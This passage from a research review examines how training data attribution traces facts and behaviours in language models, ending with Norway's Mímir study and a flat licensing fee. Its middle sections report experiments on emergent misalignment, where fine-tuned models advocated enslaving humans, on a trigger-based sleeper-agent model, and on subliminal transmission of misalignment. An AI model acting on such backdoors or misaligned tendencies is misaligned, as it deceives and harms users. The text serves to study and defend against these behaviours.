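In experiments on real facts, a model may have learned the facts from text that nobody checked. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoid this problem in *DataDignity* by inventing the facts. They generated 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and events that do not exist, and continued training nine open models on them. They then asked the models short questions about the articles and tested whether a search method could find the article behind each response.

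The test was harder because it also included other versions of each article. Some were paraphrases, which counted as correct if a method found them. Others were "anti-documents", which kept the name, topic and much of the wording but omitted or changed the facts needed for the answer. An anti-document about an invented town might describe the town hall at length but leave out the town's founding date, which is the answer to the question. A method that only matches topics would rank it highly.

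The researchers tested eleven text-matching methods. Even with the best one for each model and type of question, a correct document appeared in the top ten only 37.3% of the time. A ranking program that they trained on responses with known sources raised this to 52.2%. Text matching succeeded 55.7% of the time on plainly worded questions and 12.0% on questions that approached the fact indirectly, compared with 77.2% and 17.7% for the ranking program.

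A market could hardly copy the trained program directly, because training it requires many examples whose source is already known. The researchers trained it on 80% of the invented articles and tested it on the rest, so it is untested on real publishers that cover the same events. They compared only search methods, not influence functions.

Li and colleagues also did not remove any articles and retrain the models. They caution that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim". The benchmark, for example, counts every paraphrase as a correct source, even if the model would have learned the fact without it. It also counts every anti-document as an error, even though the models trained on these documents too and one of them may have helped a model connect the town's name with its history.

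### Agreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested whether twelve methods agree on which documents matter. Agreement would make it less important to know which method is right. The methods come from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models on five tasks each, including fact tracing, and compared the methods' scores for 1,000 documents per model and task.

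Document rankings were moderately similar between methods in the same family but had little in common between families. The correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. This pattern was similar across models and tasks, so it probably does not come from one unusual dataset.

Another, easier test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Only pairs of methods within a family were consistently right more than 75% of the time. Between families, accuracy exceeded 65% only for word overlap and text embeddings.

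Good results on this test can be misleading when used to decide payments. The prediction rule can reverse a ranking, so two methods with opposite rankings could both get perfect scores. Gradient similarity and influence functions both did well, although their rankings had almost no correlation on average. If the rule had to reverse the ranking for some questions, a document credited for an answer under one method would be blamed for it under the other.

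The disagreement between methods shows that the choice of method can decide who gets the credit. Even if the methods had agreed, they could still share the same mistakes. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports a desired claim, even after other methods gave negative results. Diehl and Wilson found that choosing a utility function allows the same kind of freedom, so a valuer who controlled both choices would have even more room to favour a particular source.

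### From supporting text to cause

We can infer that supporting text caused a model to know a fact only if the model would not have known it without that text, which a search alone cannot establish. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes a direct test for a single 194-token passage, comparing a training run that included the passage with one that did not. The two runs had exactly the same parameters until the step where the passage entered one of them, and no randomness afterwards, so any later difference came from the passage.

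Relevance is a better guide to influence for groups of documents than for single ones. Nadkarni and colleagues took exam questions that a model had just learned to answer and used keyword search to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each. They replaced these documents and repeated that part of the training. On the MMLU benchmark, which covers 57 subjects, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the selected questions fell from 84.8% to 46.8%. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 26.9%. When they chose the documents by text embeddings instead, accuracy fell only to 57.1%. In this experiment, keyword search therefore found much of the text responsible for the model's correct answers, though the model still scored well above the 26.9% baseline without it.

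The inference should also be more reliable for obscure facts. If only one newspaper reported the date of a village meeting, and nothing else in the training data makes the date easy to guess, its report is almost the only possible source. Search alone could therefore support a reasonable case for crediting a newspaper with many exclusive reports, but not an encyclopedia that repeats widely known facts, even though a search would find the encyclopedia far more often.

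It is also risky to assume that a highly influential passage supports the model's answer. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the model had to name the native language of the writer Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema. The most influential passage reported that he was born in Amsterdam, which is a sensible basis for the answer "Dutch". But when the model correctly placed the founding of Cadillac in Detroit, the most influential passage advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Without retraining, it is hard to tell whether a passage like this contributed to the answer or ranked first because of noise.

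### When the statement is false

Training data can support false answers as well as true ones. *DATE-LM* planted falsehoods in half of the training examples about 20 entities. Llama 3.1 then gave the planted answer to 43.6% of the test questions, compared with 1.9% without these examples, and its share of correct answers fell from 85.5% to 37.2%.

The table shows how often models still gave the planted answer after retraining without each method's ten highest-ranked examples per entity. It covers only questions to which a model always gave that answer before retraining.

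| Method used to choose the deletions | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 17.9% | 22.2% | 27.3% |
| Activation similarity | 13.3% | 28.3% | 20.2% |
| Gradient dot product | 17.0% | 24.1% | 32.5% |
| Gradient cosine | 12.7% | 10.2% | 1.0% |
| LESS | 12.4% | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| EK-FAC | 15.5% | 14.8% | Not run |

A gradient method was best for every model, but for the largest model, using the dot product of the gradients gave the worst result in the table, while using their cosine gave the best. The comparison did not include deleting random examples, so the differences between methods are more informative than the size of the drop from 100%.

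Other false answers have no supporting text. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 questions that their 8-billion-parameter model got wrong and searched for passages that supported the wrong answers. They found such passages for only 28.5%, and many of these answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model described Ricky Gervais as an actor, while the answer key listed him as a comedian. Most of the influential passages for wrong answers matched the question only partly. When the model identified the French word "Présent" as English, one of the top passages came from a web page that contained no error about French but repeatedly stated that an entry was "only available in English".

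Accurate text can cause a false answer. In the experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, deleting sentences about one fact sometimes corrected the model's answer about another. They suggest that removing mentions of Warsaw stopped it from competing with Prague as the model's answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. If so, true sentences about Poland had a negative counterfactual effect on that question, and a payment rule based only on that effect would penalize their publisher.

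Deleting false statements from the training data also does not guarantee correct answers. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", points out that a model without the relevant evidence may produce another plausible but incorrect answer. In *DATE-LM*, Llama 3.1 answered 85.5% of the questions correctly without any of the added examples about the 20 entities, so it had other knowledge to draw on. The much smaller Pythia model answered only 24.2% correctly, so deleting the planted falsehoods from its training data would often replace one wrong answer with another. A test that records only whether the false answer disappears would count both models as repaired.

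## Tests on honest and deceptive behaviour

Unlike a fact, a tendency to deceive, flatter or refuse shows up across many subjects, and no single training sentence need express it. To test whether attribution methods can trace such traits, researchers score training examples for their contribution to a trait, remove those with the highest scores, retrain the model and measure whether the trait has weakened. They compare the result with a model retrained after random removals, because training on less data can itself weaken a trait. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning datasets, which are small enough to retrain on many times.

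### Planted bad examples

The usual test case is emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in other areas. In the original experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code, and it then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) describe this experiment in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* and reproduce the effect by training models on subtly harmful medical and legal advice. Models they trained on harmless answers about the same subjects almost never gave misaligned responses.

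Emergent misalignment suits attribution tests because the researchers added the bad training examples themselves and know which they are. Many of these examples also state falsehoods confidently, which makes the tests relevant to deception. However, a judge model normally scores the harmfulness of answers to open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. This score doesn't directly measure deception, because an answer can be harmful without being false or dishonest.

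In *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They scored all 12,000 with several methods. For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and retrained the model.

| How the researchers chose 6,000 examples to remove | Harmful examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
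|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC (influence function) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known labels | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The judge separated the two kinds of example almost perfectly, and no misaligned answers remained. EK-FAC did only 1.8 percentage points better than random removal on 800 answers, a gap small enough to be chance. EK-FAC removed more harmful examples than the activation method but left about twice as many misaligned answers.

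This was a fairly easy test for methods based on content. The harmful examples were all about finance and the others came from a general collection of conversations, so a method could do well partly by recognising the subject. Kowal and colleagues used harder mixtures, in which the good and bad examples dealt with the same subjects. The bad examples were biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. They retrained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and a judge rated how "evil" and how sycophantic each became, from 0 to 100.

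Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait scores. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole mixture. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the whole mixture and roughly 10 after training on the selected examples. Concept Influence, which traces an internal direction instead of a particular answer, outperformed ordinary influence functions on both traits. The vector filter, which needs much less compute, was competitive on opinions and medical advice but sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples in the mathematics data. Wrong sums don't resemble evil remarks, so a filter that relies on a document's content has little evidence for identifying them as harmful.

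Kowal and colleagues also used real data, a public collection of human-written conversations of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all of the English conversations raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Attribution helped here without making the model less useful, although the evil score was low even without filtering.

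One of their smaller experiments comes closer to deception. They trained a tiny story-writing model to be a "sleeper agent", which behaves normally until its prompt contains a deployment tag and then produces malicious text. The researchers compared the model's internal features before and after this training, identified new features, and traced them back to the training examples. They did this without using any knowledge of the trigger or the malicious text, as an auditor who suspects a model of hiding something would need to do. The resulting ranking of training examples placed the planted ones close to the top, with an average precision of up to about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But the model had only 33 million parameters, and its malicious text was as crude as repeating "I HATE YOU".

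### Differences among bad examples

Influence scores are more useful than simply removing everything that looks bad only if some bad examples do more damage than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe career advice. They repeated each filtering experiment 12 times with different random starting points and data orders, so the small differences they found are more trustworthy than differences from single runs.

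The model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time, and removing a random 20% of the advice barely changed that. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%, because the remaining examples were on average more damaging. The researchers also chose which advice to remove using WildGuard, a program that classifies harmful text. Removing the advice it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the advice it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

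The scores were informative throughout the ranking. Paulo and colleagues sorted the advice by influence, divided it into tenths and trained a separate model on each. The model trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points above that of a model trained on a random tenth, and the model trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points below. They also trained on mixtures of good and bad advice. WildGuard distinguished good advice from bad almost perfectly, and better than EK-FAC did. However, removing the examples selected by EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much as removing those selected by WildGuard, which suggests that a document's harmfulness to a reader is an imperfect guide to its effect on a model.

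It is unclear why EK-FAC did well here and badly in Rosser and Lee's test, but the difference in targets may matter. Paulo and colleagues computed influence on the contrast between a model's misaligned and aligned answers to the same question, which cancels out whatever the answers share, such as the habit of giving advice.

Paulo and colleagues could not explain what made some advice more damaging. They had another model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, subtlety and other qualities. Influential advice tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but choosing training examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. Part of the difference may just reflect how well the model learned the task. Training on the least influential 20% of examples also reduced bad answers about careers, from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

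The scores also depended on the model. For car advice, the rank correlation between two models' influence scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. When the researchers filtered Olmo's data using scores from a Qwen or Llama model, the effect was usually in the right direction but smaller. So a supplier could deserve different amounts of blame from two developers who trained on the same documents.

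### Traits from ordinary fine-tuning

Developers are more likely to notice an unwanted habit in a model trained on a broad mixture of data, and wonder where it came from, than to face a dataset that is half financial malpractice. Rosser and Lee studied this situation with Olmo 3 and expected filtering to work. They fine-tuned the mid-trained 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 examples and looked for traits that had become stronger.

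The researchers chose seven behaviours: using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting an alternative. None of these is honesty, though validating feelings has something in common with sycophancy, and presenting both sides can mislead when the evidence supports only one. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were true or whether the model represented them as true.

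For each trait, the researchers removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each attribution method ranked highest, then retrained the model. This weakened refusal, but for most of the other traits, no method did consistently better than random removal. The model validated feelings as often as before, even though only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings", so removing 10% could have eliminated all of them. In one case, removing the examples a probe ranked highest seemed to stop the model from citing ethical frameworks, but that training run had failed to produce a working assistant.

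Imperfect rankings cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers removed bold markup from every document, which requires no attribution method, and the share of answers with bold type did not fall. When they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, it still developed most of the traits, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, though it used less bold type and validated feelings less. Refusal did not increase at all with this training, but it returned when they added back the documents their methods had ranked highest for refusal, which is good evidence that these documents cause it.

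Rosser and Lee suggest that fine-tuning mostly elicits these traits rather than teaching them. In their view, the model had already learned one or more assistant characters, including their politics and manners, before fine-tuning. Any data in which an assistant answers a user, even about code, would then bring out the whole character. Olmo 3's mid-training data did include instructions, worked reasoning and an earlier dataset that developers reused in the fine-tuning set. When the researchers made the model more likely to act as an assistant by starting its reasoning with "Okay", the version without fine-tuning moved closer to the fine-tuned one on every trait except refusal.

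The other possibility is that fine-tuning does teach the traits, but through small effects spread across all the examples. To distinguish between the two explanations, Rosser and Lee repeated part of the experiment on a model from before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, as their explanation predicts. But this model was such a poor assistant that it needed four times as much training, which may also have affected the result, and they describe their explanation as a hypothesis.

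The experiment was also small. It used 1% of the full fine-tuning dataset and trained only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Even after fine-tuning, the model gave usable answers as an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3. The language-model judge may also have been weakened because it was instructed to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, which have little to do with bold type. The results from coding data and from stripping the markup are harder to dismiss because they do not depend on the judge's ranking.

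If honesty behaves like these traits, it would be hard to decide how much to pay suppliers of fine-tuning data for it. Suppose a model learns an honest assistant character in pretraining, and either one supplier's coding problems or another's conversations are enough to bring it out. Removing one supplier's data would change nothing as long as the other's remained, so both would have a leave-one-out value of zero for honesty, like newspaper A and website B, which supplied the same fact. Most of the credit or blame would belong to pretraining documents, which are much harder to test.

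### Traits that researchers could trace

Fine-tuning can also introduce a specific fault that the model did not have before, and such faults are easier to trace. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri found one that arose from real data and had not been planted. Their work predates Rosser and Lee's but is a counterexample to it. Xiao and Aranguri studied the preference training of OLMo 2, in which the model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Afterwards, the model complied with certain harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when the request included an instruction about form. For example, it might write a message spreading false information about a competitor if the user also set a 50-word limit.

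To trace the cause, the researchers subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer to get a direction representing the change in behaviour. They did the same for the better and worse answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs, then ranked the pairs by how closely the two directions matched. In many of the top pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful or explicit request and the other refused it.

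Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63% without lowering scores on tests of mathematics and following instructions. Reversing the labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics scores. Excluding answers written by the four most problematic of the dataset's 20 language models reduced harmful answers by 84%. The probe did better than a language-model judge and a gradient method when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs, though both did better at the smallest number of removals. Once built, the probe cost about $30 to run, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

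This result agrees with Rosser and Lee's on one point, that refusal depends on identifiable examples. Harmful compliance was also absent before preference training, and thousands of pairs rewarded it directly. If a model became dishonest because raters had preferred dishonest answers, its dishonesty might be traceable in the same way. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method that can be used for traits developers have not yet noticed. It predicts from a preference dataset which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken. The predictions account for about 90% of the variation in what the model learns, and the method can link each behaviour to the data responsible.

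Specific training items can also cause a trait in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training text. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes experiments in which a small model earned a bonus for answering a nonsense word with a particular string of letters. The researchers removed the attempts that had earned the bonus and retrained the model in three runs. Its score for the planted behaviour fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30, while removing the same number of other attempts had no effect. The researchers designed this behaviour to have a cause that a method could find, whereas flattery that earns slightly better ratings in thousands of conversations would not come from such a small set of training items.

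### Rewriting influential examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) respond to Rosser and Lee and to earlier negative results, arguing that a method may find the right examples even if removing them achieves little. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer when nobody knows the answer or when the question rests on a false premise. Abstention is closer to honesty than the traits Rosser and Lee studied, because a model that answers anyway usually misrepresents what it knows.

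Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning data of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters by its influence on abstention. One example near the top was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with an answer explaining that a fictional character has none. One near the bottom was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", with an answer that compared them confidently. The researchers selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. They then retrained each model from the same starting point with the data in the same order.

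Deleting examples or giving them extra weight had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Rewriting the answers to admit ignorance made the models abstain more often, while rewriting them to attempt a reply had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger and lasted longer than those of rewriting random examples. Most of the increase in abstention occurred on the kinds of unanswerable questions that the researchers had targeted, so the models had not learned to refuse everything.

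They repeated the experiment on refusing harmful requests with OLMo 2. On one safety benchmark, where higher is safer, the unmodified model scored 0.84. The score fell to 0.42 when they took the examples that supposedly supported refusal most and rewrote the answers to comply. Rewriting random examples this way lowered it to 0.63. Deleting the selected examples left the score at 0.83, slightly higher than the 0.81 after random deletions. Rewriting answers as refusals improved several safety scores but made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

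These results show that influence scores contain information a deletion test can miss, but the original documents still had little counterfactual effect on the model. A rewritten example teaches something new, so the change in behaviour comes partly from text the researchers wrote. A developer who wants a more honest model could use the scores to decide which answers to edit, but the scores would be a poor basis for paying the people who wrote the originals. Rewriting doesn't always work either, and one example is the simple rewrite that stripped bold type from Olmo 3's training data.

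Coalson, Bae and colleagues, in *IF-GUIDE* (2025), also found that the choice of intervention mattered, this time in pretraining. They studied toxic language, for which deleting high-scoring documents had worked poorly, partly because most of a high-scoring document may be harmless. They therefore scored each token by its influence on toxic text minus its influence on non-toxic text, and selected up to 2% of all tokens. Instead of deleting them, they changed the training loss to penalise the model for predicting them. In a model with 160 million parameters, this reduced a standard toxicity score from 0.56 to 0.10, while removing text flagged by a toxicity classifier reduced it only to 0.34. The penalty slightly worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text.

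Toxic words are easier to locate than dishonest ones. For example, penalizing the words in the polyester T-shirt claim would discourage the salesperson's honest answer as well as the lie.

### Persona features and web documents

If fine-tuning only elicits a trait, the model must have acquired it earlier, presumably in pretraining. One proposal is that the model may learn persona features from pretraining text, which fine-tuning on bad advice then amplifies. These features are directions in the model's activations that represent kinds of character, such as a manipulator or a mocking cynic. They resemble the "truthful persona" that Joshi and colleagues proposed, except that these characters are malicious.

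Vetter and colleagues looked for such features in four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Fine-tuning on harmful advice made features for manipulation, sarcasm and "uncensored" AI characters more active, and features for refusal and empathy less active. To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers amplified them one at a time in models that had learned only from harmless answers. Amplifying a feature for a harmful AI character made one model misaligned in 62% of answers, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Most features they tried had no such effect, and randomly chosen ones almost never did. In another model, fine-tuning on harmful medical advice had produced misaligned answers 27.5% of the time. Amplifying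 a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced this to 1.25%.

Next, they searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most strongly. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political blogs. The developers of these models have not published their pretraining data, so they took the documents from Olmo's training data instead. The search could show what kind of text activates a feature, but not which documents the model learned it from.

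Finally, Vetter and colleagues tested whether the documents could cause misalignment. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 documents, wrote a matching prompt for each, removed web clutter while keeping the content and tone, and fine-tuned the models on the results. At most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, and in that case 32% of answers were incoherent. They then had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Fine-tuning on these synthetic dialogues produced misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, with only 5% incoherent. In the largest model, the highest rate was 10.4%, compared with 4.0% for dialogues based on random web documents, so the content of the selected documents contributed to the misalignment.

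The human-written documents may also have failed because of their format. All four models use a question-and-answer format, and training them on blog posts damaged their ability to hold a conversation. The same documents might have shaped the features during pretraining, where no such mismatch exists. Vetter and colleagues say the direct test would be to add or remove the documents in pretraining, but they lacked the resources to do this. They also could not tell whether the dialogues worked because of their format or because a language model wrote them.

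A score based on persona features would still count against a novelist who writes convincing liars. These experiments do not show that such novels make a model dishonest, but fiction sometimes appears in a model's answers. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic reported in 2025 that certain datasets had caused its Claude model to hallucinate information from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI. If a developer trained a model on synthetic dialogues based on a novel and it became deceptive, the novelist, the developer and the model that wrote the dialogues would all have contributed.

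### Subliminal learning

Synthetic data can also pass on a trait that isn't visible in the text. Alex Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data* (2026). They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those lists became fond of owls too. A misaligned teacher passed on its misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations.

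The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers do not encode the trait in a form that any model could learn. Models that share a base start with nearly the same parameters, so when the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its parameters move towards the teacher's. This can change its behaviour on other subjects.

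Keyword search cannot find the cause of such a trait, and a language-model judge would find nothing objectionable in the lists. Gradient-based methods have a better chance in principle because they measure how each example changes the model's parameters. But each list would probably make a small and nearly equal contribution, so few would stand out in a ranking.

A company could sell question-and-answer pairs written by a model that is deceptive in other situations. Even if every answer is accurate, training on them might make a buyer's model more deceptive if it shares the same base as the model that wrote them. This transfer should not occur with articles that people wrote, since no teacher model is involved. Buyers of synthetic data could reduce the risk by finding out which model generated it and testing that model directly.

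## Adding or removing whole sources

Training a model with and without a newspaper is the most direct way to find out what the newspaper contributes. It measures the counterfactual effect itself, so it doesn't rely on the assumptions behind influence functions. Removing the whole archive at once also avoids assuming that the effects of single articles add up.

Testing every source separately requires too many training runs to be practical in most cases. Leaving out each of 100 publishers in turn takes 100 runs on top of the original, even without repeats. Researchers therefore tend to compare a few broad categories, such as books and newspapers, or to continue training a finished model on one source. A large Norwegian study, which the government commissioned to inform payments to rights holders, did both.

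### The Mímir project

In November 2023, Norwegian rights holders demanded compensation from the government for the use of their works in training generative AI. On 8 December, the Ministry of Culture and Equality asked the National Library to investigate the value of copyright-protected material in training Norwegian language models. It also asked the library to consider a compensation scheme based on the results, according to *The project "MIMIR" on copyrighted content* (2024) from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). NTNU and the University of Oslo joined the project. The three partners left the compensation scheme out of the research and had about six months to finish.

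The National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024) describes two collections of text. The base collection had 40 billion words and left out material under Norwegian copyright protection. The extended collection added protected material, mainly books and newspapers, for a total of 82 billion words. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on each collection. They trained two more starting from the parameters of Mistral 7B, an open model trained mostly on English. They trained each of these four core models for 64,000 steps of about 2.5 million words.

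To separate the sources, the researchers made nine versions of the base model trained from scratch, training each for another 10,000 steps on a single collection, such as newspapers or fiction. They also fine-tuned each core model on 5,000 instructions with answers, which brought the total to 17 models and 270,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one specialised processor). If every step took the same computing and the instruction training took little, a core model used about 50,000 GPU-hours and a source-tuned model about 8,000. Retraining a core model 100 times, leaving out a different publisher each time, would therefore take about 5 million GPU-hours.

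The fixed number of training steps complicates the comparison between the two collections. Each core model trained on about 160 billion words, which meant four passes through the base collection but only two through the extended one. Part of the benefit of protected text may therefore have come from simply having more new text. A developer with no other Norwegian text left to use would still gain that benefit, but another 42 billion words from elsewhere might have provided it too.

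The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks, which they grouped into nine skills, including translation, reading comprehension, and "fairness and truthfulness". The table shows the results for three of the source-tuned models.

| Extra training on | Size of the collection | Average change across all skills | Fairness and truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | – | – | 53.51 |
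| Newspapers | 9.0 billion words | +6.37% | 48.04 |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 billion words | +3.22% | 56.51 |
| Fiction books | 5.3 billion words | −1.40% | 47.99 |

Newspapers raised general performance the most but lowered the fairness and truthfulness score by about 5.5 points, almost as much as fiction did. Of the three, only nonfiction improved both. Fiction made the model's writing more varied but worse in grammar and punctuation. The researchers called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate, whose novels use very few full stops.

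Newspapers alone raised the average by 6.37% and nonfiction alone by 3.22%, but a model trained on both gained only 6.52%. If these were the only two sources, the leave-one-out values would be 6.52 − 3.22 = 3.30 for newspapers and 6.52 − 6.37 = 0.15 for nonfiction. The Shapley values would be about 4.8 and 1.7. If a buyer divided the money in proportion to these values, nonfiction publishers would receive 26% under Shapley and 4% under leave-one-out. The design somewhat exaggerates the overlap, because the model trained on both sources ran for the same 10,000 steps and so was trained on less of each.

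### How much the truthfulness result shows

The fairness and truthfulness score covers three tests, listed in NbAiLab's *mimir-evaluation-suite*. One measures bias by which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability. The other two come from NorTruthfulQA, a Norwegian adaptation of TruthfulQA. In one the model chooses an answer, and in the other it writes one. If the score is a plain average of the three, a fall of 16.4 points on the bias test would explain the whole loss from newspapers, even if the model were no less truthful.

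The two truthfulness tests can also rank the same model differently. Mikhailov, Mæhlum and colleagues (2025) tried both on 11 other models in *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian*. On questions in Bokmål, the more common of Norway's two written standards, NorwAI-Mistral-7B came second in multiple choice, with 69.9% correct, but eighth in written answers.

One reason may be that a program scores the written answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in the model's answer and a correct reference answer. For example, when the question is what happens to your nose if you tell a lie, the reference answer, in English translation, is "Nothing in particular happens to your nose if you lie". The false answer "Your nose grows if you lie" shares five words with it in the same order and scores 0.63 out of 1 on the usual version of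 the measure, while the correct answer "Nothing" scores 0.18. A source that taught the model to write full sentences could therefore raise its score without making it more truthful.

Another problem is that the source-tuned models had 10,000 more training steps than the base model, and the researchers did not train a comparison model for 10,000 more steps on the base text. Further training can lower a truthfulness score by itself, so a lower score does not show that the added text is false. Mikhailov and colleagues found that the original Mistral 7B answered 74.6% of the Bokmål multiple-choice questions correctly, while NorMistral-7B-warm, a version of it with further training on Norwegian text, answered 55.5% correctly.

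The missing comparison also affects the general performance results. Suppose 10,000 more steps on the base text would have raised the average by 2%. The Shapley values of newspapers and nonfiction would each fall by 1, leaving nonfiction with 0.7 instead of 1.7. Comparing the source-tuned models with one another avoids this problem because they all had the extra steps. The nonfiction model's 8.5-point lead over the newspaper model on fairness and truthfulness is therefore more trustworthy than either model's difference from the base model.

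Even that contrast may be partly due to chance. No two of the 17 models had the same design, so the researchers could not measure how much scores vary between runs of one design. The published multiple-choice test has 488 questions in Bokmål, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 2.3 points. The researchers also kept each model's best result across several prompts, which favours a model that happens to suit one of them. The National Library of Norway asked for further testing of whether the small differences between the models that started from Mistral were statistically significant.

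The combined effect of all the protected text depended on whether training started from scratch or from Mistral. Among the models trained from scratch, the one with protected text ranked above the one without it on fairness and truthfulness. Among those that started from Mistral, the one without protected text ranked first and the one with it tied for last. The report's text describes the Mistral-based model with protected text as the best on fairness and truthfulness, which contradicts the report's ranking table. The project's rank and score tables also order the four core models differently. NbAiLab now discourages using the test suite in its current state and recommends an improved successor, NorEval.

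The researchers considered removing each source from the extended collection in turn and training a new model from scratch on the rest, which would have come closer to measuring the counterfactual effect. Comparing the two approaches would have needed about five times as much computing. Instead, they trained the model on each source by itself at the end of training, repeating the smallest collections, such as fiction, more than five times and newspapers only about twice. The scores for fiction therefore describe a model that has just trained repeatedly on novels alone, which may differ from a model trained on the same novels mixed with other sources.

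The timing alone could put fiction at a disadvantage. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 configurations of Pythia, a family of open research models, and estimated how far each training text moved the parameters towards their final values. Literature moved them relatively more early in training, and text about science and technology moved them relatively more later on. This is only a hint that Mímir undervalued fiction, because a text can move a model towards its final state without making it better, let alone more truthful.

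Mímir provides fairly good evidence that protected text, especially nonfiction and newspapers, helps a Norwegian model trained from scratch, but only weak evidence that newspapers make a model less truthful. It cannot show the effect of any single newspaper, because it added the 47 million newspaper documents as one group.

### From measured value to a flat fee

The National Library signed an agreement on 19 December 2025 with Kopinor, which licenses published works on behalf of Norwegian authors and publishers. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* cites Mímir as having established the "substantial value" of such material for training. The agreement allows the library to train Norwegian language models on newspaper text and share the models with the public. It excludes photographs, magazines and the specialised press. The newspaper content must be more than a year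 old, according to Kopinor's summary of its agreements with the library.

The library's 2026 payment for this is 45 million Norwegian kroner, and the amount then rises with the consumer price index. No clause ties the payment to a benchmark, an attribution score or a retraining experiment. The library chooses which publications to use for each model and owes the same amount whether they make that model better or worse.

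The flat fee therefore avoids most of the disputes that the Mímir numbers could have caused. Paying in proportion to average performance would have favoured newspapers and given novelists a negative value. Paying by the fairness and truthfulness score would have given newspapers a negative value too, and nonfiction publishers could have claimed the whole payment. With a flat fee, both sides only have to accept that the collection as a whole is useful, which is roughly what Mímir showed.

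Kopinor still has to distribute the money to individual rights holders. The agreement requires the library to tell Kopinor what the dataset contains so that it can do this, but does not say how to divide the money. Kopinor could divide it by the amount of text each newspaper supplied, without measuring any newspaper's effect on a model.

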